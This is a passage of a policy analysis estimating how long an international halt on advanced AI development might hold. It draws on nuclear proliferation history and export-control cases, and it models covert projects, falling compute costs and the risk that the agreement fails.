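Not all help is equally useful to a nuclear program. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the network of Pakistan's A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, slowed its customers. Khan had stolen plans for a complicated centrifuge that its European designers had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not include the designers' tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical know-how. Pakistan took six years to get the design working, whereas countries that developed a simpler centrifuge themselves took about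 two years on average.

The network also exposed its customers to detection. American and British intelligence knew of shipments to Libya by 2000, and they knew enough about the network to track a cargo of parts from the factory to the ship they intercepted in 2003. North Korea did better with Khan's technology, but its first bomb used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not speed up that bomb.

Civilian nuclear power may similarly both help and hinder the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue the bomb, or to get it once they had started. Miller accepts that reactors give a state useful skills and materials. But they also give foreign intelligence agencies purchases, buildings and scientists to watch, and the state more to lose from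 sanctions. This gives some support to MIRI's decision to keep chips running in declared data centres, where a government that cheated would risk its legal supply of computing power.

### Soviet computers and Indian rocket engines

Almost every government wants better computers, whereas few wanted a nuclear bomb badly enough to build one. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of listed strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. At a 1963 press conference, Kennedy said there was "pressure always to dilute this list" because some allies depended on trade, but that NATO members had generally observed it so far.

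One way to estimate the lag is to compare equivalent machines. IBM delivered its first System/360 mainframes in 1965, and the Soviet bloc began producing compatible copies in the early 1970s, about seven years later. Export controls probably caused only part of that lag, because planned economies had many other problems. This was also the time needed to copy an existing machine, which is easier than inventing one.

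The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries set up in 1987, restricts exports of long-range missiles and their components. In 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make more. Under American pressure, Russia withheld the technology in 1993 and sold India only finished engines. India first successfully flew a cryogenic engine of its own in January 2014, about 20 years later.

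That probably overstates the effect of the refusal, since India could still buy engines and so had less urgent need to develop its own. The refusal also did little to slow India's missile program, because India had already tested a long-range ballistic missile in 1989. North Korea, a far more determined target, tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017, 30 years after the Missile Technology Control Regime began.

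Each case is a single example, and China's long effort to make its own EUV machines is unfinished. The cases suggest that refusing to sell complex hardware can delay a capable state by several years to two decades. They provide much weaker evidence about a technology that people can copy as a file.

### Programmes missing from the record

Only ten of the world's nearly 200 countries have built nuclear weapons, but most of the others never tried. Counting all the others as stopped by controls would give a success rate of 95 per cent and make controls look much better than they were, because a country's decision not to try is no evidence that it would have failed.

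Leaving out every state without a programme causes the opposite error. In the 1960s, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both refused. Jo and Gartzke record Egypt as never having had a weapons programme, because its ambitions never turned into one. If the refusals were the reason, controls succeeded in a case that no table of programme lengths includes.

Sagan (2011) warns in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that data on weapons programmes may be inaccurate or incomplete. Hymans's list would omit a secret effort that ended without anyone noticing, whereas a successful one would probably have come to light eventually. The real success rate may therefore be lower than ten in 17, or 59 per cent. Five undiscovered failures would reduce it to 45 per cent.

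Known nuclear programmes give some idea of how long a secret can last. Iraq hid the scale of its effort for about nine years, and outsiders learned of Syria's in 2007, about six years after it began. Both are roughly consistent with the 8 per cent yearly chance of detection in the earlier example, which gives a project a 47 per cent chance of staying hidden for nine years. But Iraq's secret came out because of a war and might otherwise have lasted longer.

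Force also ended some programmes before it was clear how long they would have taken. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor, and the Gulf War and its aftermath ended Iraq's main effort. Other governments had weaker reasons to continue. Montgomery thinks Brazil, for example, lacked a clear motive. Programmes therefore did not always end because the technology was too hard.

### How AI differs from the bomb

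Scher and colleagues want governments to draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison is weakest on how quickly the task gets easier, which matters most to the holding-time formula.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. If the cost of building a first bomb had fallen threefold a year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may be doing, another country could have repeated the project ten years later for about $34,000. But Iraq spent a billion dollars 40 years later and failed. Kemp argued that the technology needed for the bomb had stayed the same while countries slowly became more capable.

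A slow nuclear programme therefore gained little by waiting, whereas a slow AI project could gain a lot. The later successful nuclear programmes took 17 years on average. Over that time, threefold annual progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 130 million, so even a badly managed project could probably succeed by waiting for better methods and copying them. If research restrictions held progress to 1.3-fold a year, as MIRI hopes they might, the reduction would be about 86-fold, and the nuclear record is a much better guide to that kind of halt.

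The centrifuge is the closest nuclear parallel to the low-compute training method that Byrnes expects. Earlier enrichment plants were enormous, but a centrifuge plant could be small enough to hide. According to Kemp, controls on the technology became mostly ineffective within about 20 years of the basic centrifuge's invention, but few additional states built bombs. This is encouraging for a halt only if governments and everyone else with enough chips would show similar restraint.

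Leaders might show less restraint with advanced AI than with nuclear weapons, because AI would be useful in ways that the bomb is not. Hymans argues that nuclear weapons are useless for almost all military purposes, so only unusual leaders want them. Companies and armies would have many uses for better AI. But a leader who believed that superintelligence would kill its makers would have less reason to build it than to build a bomb. Restraint in a halt would therefore depend heavily on whether leaders kept believing in the danger.

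The physical materials differ too. Hymans notes that of the 17 states, only India had ready access to separated fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, when it started. Getting this material, which can't be copied, is usually the hardest step. A covert AI project would start with working hidden chips and could copy algorithms, and perhaps whole models. While a stolen centrifuge design was of limited use without its designers, a stolen model can run on anyone's chips if they have enough of them.

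Tacit knowledge would still matter for training a *new* model, and a state that could not manage nuclear scientists might do no better with AI researchers. Montgomery expects digital technologies to face many of the old barriers to successful use, but he agrees that they are much harder to keep from spreading. He is writing about how AI and 3D printing might help nuclear programmes, not about whether governments could control AI.

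AI controls have an advantage over nuclear controls because chipmaking is more concentrated. Kroenig's list of sensitive nuclear transfers includes six supplier countries: the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, Germany and Pakistan. A state that one supplier refused could try another, or build a basic centrifuge itself. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, which is a narrower bottleneck than any nuclear control ever had. But this bottleneck only helps stop states from getting new chips, and millions of older ones already exist.

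### What the record supports for each kind of actor

The early nuclear programmes are the best comparison for a large, well-organised state. Six of the seven succeeded within ten years, including China, which took nine while poor and isolated. Five to ten years is therefore a reasonable first guess for a covert project by a state like the United States or China, if the remaining research is about as hard as inventing the bomb was. The guess could be too low, because most of the early programmes did not have to hide from inspectors or work with a small fraction of their country's resources, or too high, because a covert project would already have its chips.

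Controls may have delayed the successful nuclear programmes by anywhere from almost nothing to about ten years. The low estimate follows from Hymans's view that management caused the slowdown, and the high estimate attributes the whole delay to controls. The seven-year Soviet lag in computers falls within that range. India's rocket engines took longer, but India had less need to hurry.

A weaker state would probably take much longer or fail. Eight of the ten nuclear weapons programmes that began in 1970 or later had produced no weapon after 20 years. This is good evidence that a halt could hold for a long time against such states only if research restrictions work. Otherwise the task would get easier each year, and their slow progress would matter less.

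The record is of very little use for judging small actors. In the early 1980s the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Hymans quotes, thought that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in that decade or the next. None is known to have done so. But private groups have had no practical way to make fissile material, whereas anyone with half a million dollars could buy the 16 H100s in the earlier examples. Their failure to build a bomb is therefore no reason to estimate a longer holding time against small actors.

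## The estimates compared on common assumptions

The nuclear record suggests that a capable state might need five to ten years for a covert AI project. Published forecasts for a halt run from a few months to several decades, largely because the forecasters consider different actors, count different events as failure and assume different restrictions.

The table compares the main figures. "Modelled" figures are calculations from stated inputs, and "judged" figures are informed guesses. One row comes from outside the debate about halts. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* is the full write-up of the earlier model of attacks on AI infrastructure.

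| Estimate | Who ends the delay | What counts as failure | Restrictions | Years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Anyone | AI progress continues | Chips only | "A few months" | Judged |
| Scher and colleagues, United States pauses alone | Nearest Chinese company | It reaches today's frontier | American development only | About 0.5 | Judged |
| *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* | A government that keeps racing | Superintelligence | None agreed, chips destroyed | Delay of 1 to 5 | Modelled |
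| Scher and colleagues, chip limits alone | Small actors | Home computers become dangerous | Chips and training runs | "A few" | Judged from a measured trend |
| AI Futures Project, covert branch | Covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents | TED-AI | Plan A | About 13 | Modelled |
| AI Futures Project, breakdown | Member governments | The deal ends or weakens badly | Plan A | 50% chance within 10 | Judged |
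| Kokotajlo's hidden cluster | Covert project with 100,000 chips | Superintelligence | Chip industry dismantled | About 15 | Judged |
| Commenter on dismantling | States that resume the race | Cutting-edge AI | Chip industry dismantled | 10 to 20 after the deal fails | Judged |
| Plan A* | Not specified | Not specified | Supply of chips | 15 to 30 | Judged |
| Byrnes | Anyone with about ten H100s | Someone finds a brain-like method | Any limits on large clusters | 5 to 25 from 2025 | Judged |
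| Scher and colleagues, full agreement | Anyone | Superintelligence | Chips, training and research | Decades, if necessary | Judged |

The two modelled figures for AI progress are not independent. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* takes its account of software progress from the AI Futures Project and its chip supply forecast from Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2040*. The person who proposed Plan A* also worked on the scenario, and Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI. Agreement between neighbouring rows is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

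Unlike the other estimates, the commenter's 10 to 20 years starts when the agreement ends, so it would be added to however long the agreement had lasted. It covers rebuilding the chip industry and training advanced AI again, assuming everyone tries to go at full speed. The added time would be shorter if better algorithms had meanwhile made the surviving chips enough to train advanced AI.

### Holding times for small actors

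The table below uses the holding-time formula, T = ln(G) / (ln a + ln h), to compare the technical assumptions. The middle column uses the 500-fold gap between 16 H100s and a danger line of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The gap is 80-fold if inspectors can reliably find only clusters of 100 or more H100s and the danger line stays the same. It is 10,000-fold between 16 H100s and a danger line of 10^28 FLOP.

The first number in each cell applies if the actor's computing power stays fixed, either because inspectors enforce the cap or because chips stop getting cheaper. The second applies if price-performance keeps growing by 49 per cent a year and only money limits the actor.

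| Yearly fall in compute needed | 80-fold gap | 500-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.1 / 1.0 years | 1.5 / 1.4 years | 2.2 / 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 / 1.3 years | 2.1 / 1.8 years | 3.1 / 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 / 1.6 years | 2.7 / 2.3 years | 4.0 / 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.0 / 2.9 years | 5.7 / 4.2 years | 8.4 / 6.2 years |
| 10-fold, slowed sixfold (1.47-fold) | 11 / 5.6 years | 16 / 7.9 years | 24 / 12 years |
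| 3-fold, slowed sixfold (1.20-fold) | 24 / 7.5 years | 34 / 11 years | 50 / 16 years |

The sixfold slowdown in the last two rows is illustrative, since the AI Futures Project's factor of six does not apply directly to small actors. Its size is plausible, though, because the resulting 34 years at the threefold rate and 16 years at the tenfold rate fall within the ranges from the earlier model of a tenfold compute cut. That model gave 18 to 120 years at the threefold rate and 8 to 17 years at the tenfold rate, depending on whether the number of researchers kept growing.

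When research is unrestricted, how long a halt holds depends mostly on algorithmic progress. In the 500-fold case, freezing hardware adds a year and a half if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only about seven weeks if they improve 60-fold. If research is slowed to a sixth of the threefold rate, the same freeze adds 23 years, because cheaper chips would otherwise account for more than two-thirds of the rate at which the gap closes.

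The two measures prolong a halt much more together than separately. A hardware freeze alone extends it from 4.2 years to 5.7, and a sixfold research slowdown alone extends it to 11, but both together extend it to 34. If chips kept getting cheaper, an actor limited by money would close the 500-fold gap in 15.6 years even if algorithms never improved again. A plan that restricts only research therefore cannot hold for several decades against such an actor unless the gap is much larger.

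Proportionally, the size of the gap affects the holding time less than the rate of progress does. The largest gap in the table is 125 times the smallest, but its holding times are only about twice as long. The difference in years can still be large. A danger line 1,000 times higher adds 6.3 years if progress is threefold a year, and 38 years if research is six times slower and hardware is frozen.

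Past forecasts give little reason for confidence about where the danger line is. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews attempts to predict human-level AI by estimating how much computing the brain does and when developers would have that much. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the compute needed for training and allowed for better algorithms, had a median of 2050.

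### What the long estimates assume about research

Solving the formula for the annual rate of progress shows what each long estimate requires. For the 500-fold gap to last 15 to 30 years, as the proposer of Plan A* expects, the compute needed must fall only 1.2- to 1.5-fold a year, and cheaper hardware must not help close the gap. Kokotajlo's story of a hidden cluster implies a rate of 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, and MIRI's guesses about its chip limits and research ban imply about 1.3-fold. The proposed policies differ widely, but all these estimates require algorithms to improve at roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the threefold rate.

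If algorithms were improving tenfold a year before the halt, research would have to become 6 to 11 times slower for the halt to hold for the same 15 to 30 years. Much of the disagreement between short and long estimates is therefore about whether governments, or a shortage of chips, could slow research that much.

Barnett's estimate of a "few months" doesn't fit the same calculation, because the compute needed would have to fall 250,000-fold a year to close a 500-fold gap in six months. The estimate makes more sense if the halt starts very close to the danger line.

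Estimates are also longer if they assume that small actors cannot use most new methods. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a 16-chip cluster got only the other 10 per cent, the 5.7 years would become 57. But a method that works best on large clusters can still help a smaller one. In the earlier calculation for a discovery like the transformer, whose benefits grow with scale, the small actor's handicap was about two years.

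### Adding the risk that the agreement fails

The AI Futures Project's estimates for Plan A imply a yearly risk of about 6.7 per cent for political failure and about 1 per cent for covert success. If both risks are constant and independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives the share of halts that remain intact.

| Years since the start | No political failure | No covert success | Neither |
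|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 95% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 20 | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| 30 | 13% | 73% | 9% |

Half of all halts would fail within 8.7 years even if no small actor closed the gap. When small actors are included, the average time to the first failure of any kind is 3.5 years, assuming the 500-fold gap, threefold progress and improving hardware. Slowing research sixfold and freezing hardware raises that average to 11.7 years. Together, these two measures make the small-actor limit eight times as long but the average halt only a little over three times as long.

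These figures use risks taken from Plan A, and a full halt could be either more stable or less stable. They also assume that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful. An algorithmic breakthrough would help a covert project and put more strain on the agreement, because inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. The two failures could even be the same event. Forethought describes a government that breaks the deal and copies its trained models and research out of its data centres just before the other side destroys the centres.

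Over ten years, though, assuming independence hardly affects the estimate. Under that assumption, 45 per cent of halts would survive. The figure would be 50 per cent if covert projects succeeded only where the agreement would have failed anyway, and 40 per cent if the two failures never coincided.

The assumption of constant risk is a more serious problem. A covert project that needs 13 or 14 years is unlikely to succeed in its first year, so that risk should start near zero and rise. Political risk could also rise as inspections become more intrusive, or fall as governments learn to trust the inspectors.

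Uncertainty about the political risk also makes long halts more likely than the table shows. Suppose that half of possible agreements are sturdy, with a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and half are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of lasting ten years is still 50 per cent, but the average chance of lasting thirty is 36 per cent instead of 13, because most of the agreements that survive the first decade are sturdy. With the covert risk included, about 27 per cent of halts would last thirty years, three times the figure in the table.

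Some arms-control treaties have lasted longer than a constant 6.7 per cent annual risk would predict. At that rate, an agreement would have about a 2 per cent chance of lasting 56 years, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has since 1970. The treaty is a favourable example, since people remember the agreements that lasted. It also stayed in force while other countries acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which left. They think a single superintelligence anywhere would be too many, so by their standard a halt with the same record would have failed.

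### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats progress as smooth, which gives a halt of 5.7 years. Suppose instead that all progress comes from discoveries as valuable as the transformer, each worth a factor of 7.2, and that they arrive at random but progress still averages threefold a year. Four such discoveries would close the 500-fold gap. They have a one-in-ten chance of all arriving within 3.1 years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 12, so the halt could easily last half or twice as long as 5.7 years, even if everyone agreed on the average rate of progress.

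Governments could also respond to progress by lowering the limits. In the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body can immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The changes lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council approves them, and the United States and China can each veto them.

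How useful this power is depends on the pace of research. At threefold annual progress, the coalition would have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years to keep the gap at 500-fold. If research were six times slower, the coalition would have 15 years. Washington and Beijing could also disagree about each reduction.

The last omission is that AI systems might do more and more of the research. If research speeds up at a continuous rate g, and T₀ is the holding time without any acceleration, the holding time with fixed hardware becomes

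T = ln(1 + g × T₀) / g

If research doubles in speed every five years, g is 0.139. The 5.7-year halt then lasts 4.2 years, and the 34-year halt lasts about 13. A doubling every two years would reduce them to 3.1 and 7.3 years. Acceleration shortens a long halt far more than a short one because it has longer to build up.

Forethought thinks such acceleration could probably continue without more chips. If so, even the slower of the two accelerations above would reduce the most optimistic result for the 500-fold gap to less than the 15 years claimed for Plan A*.
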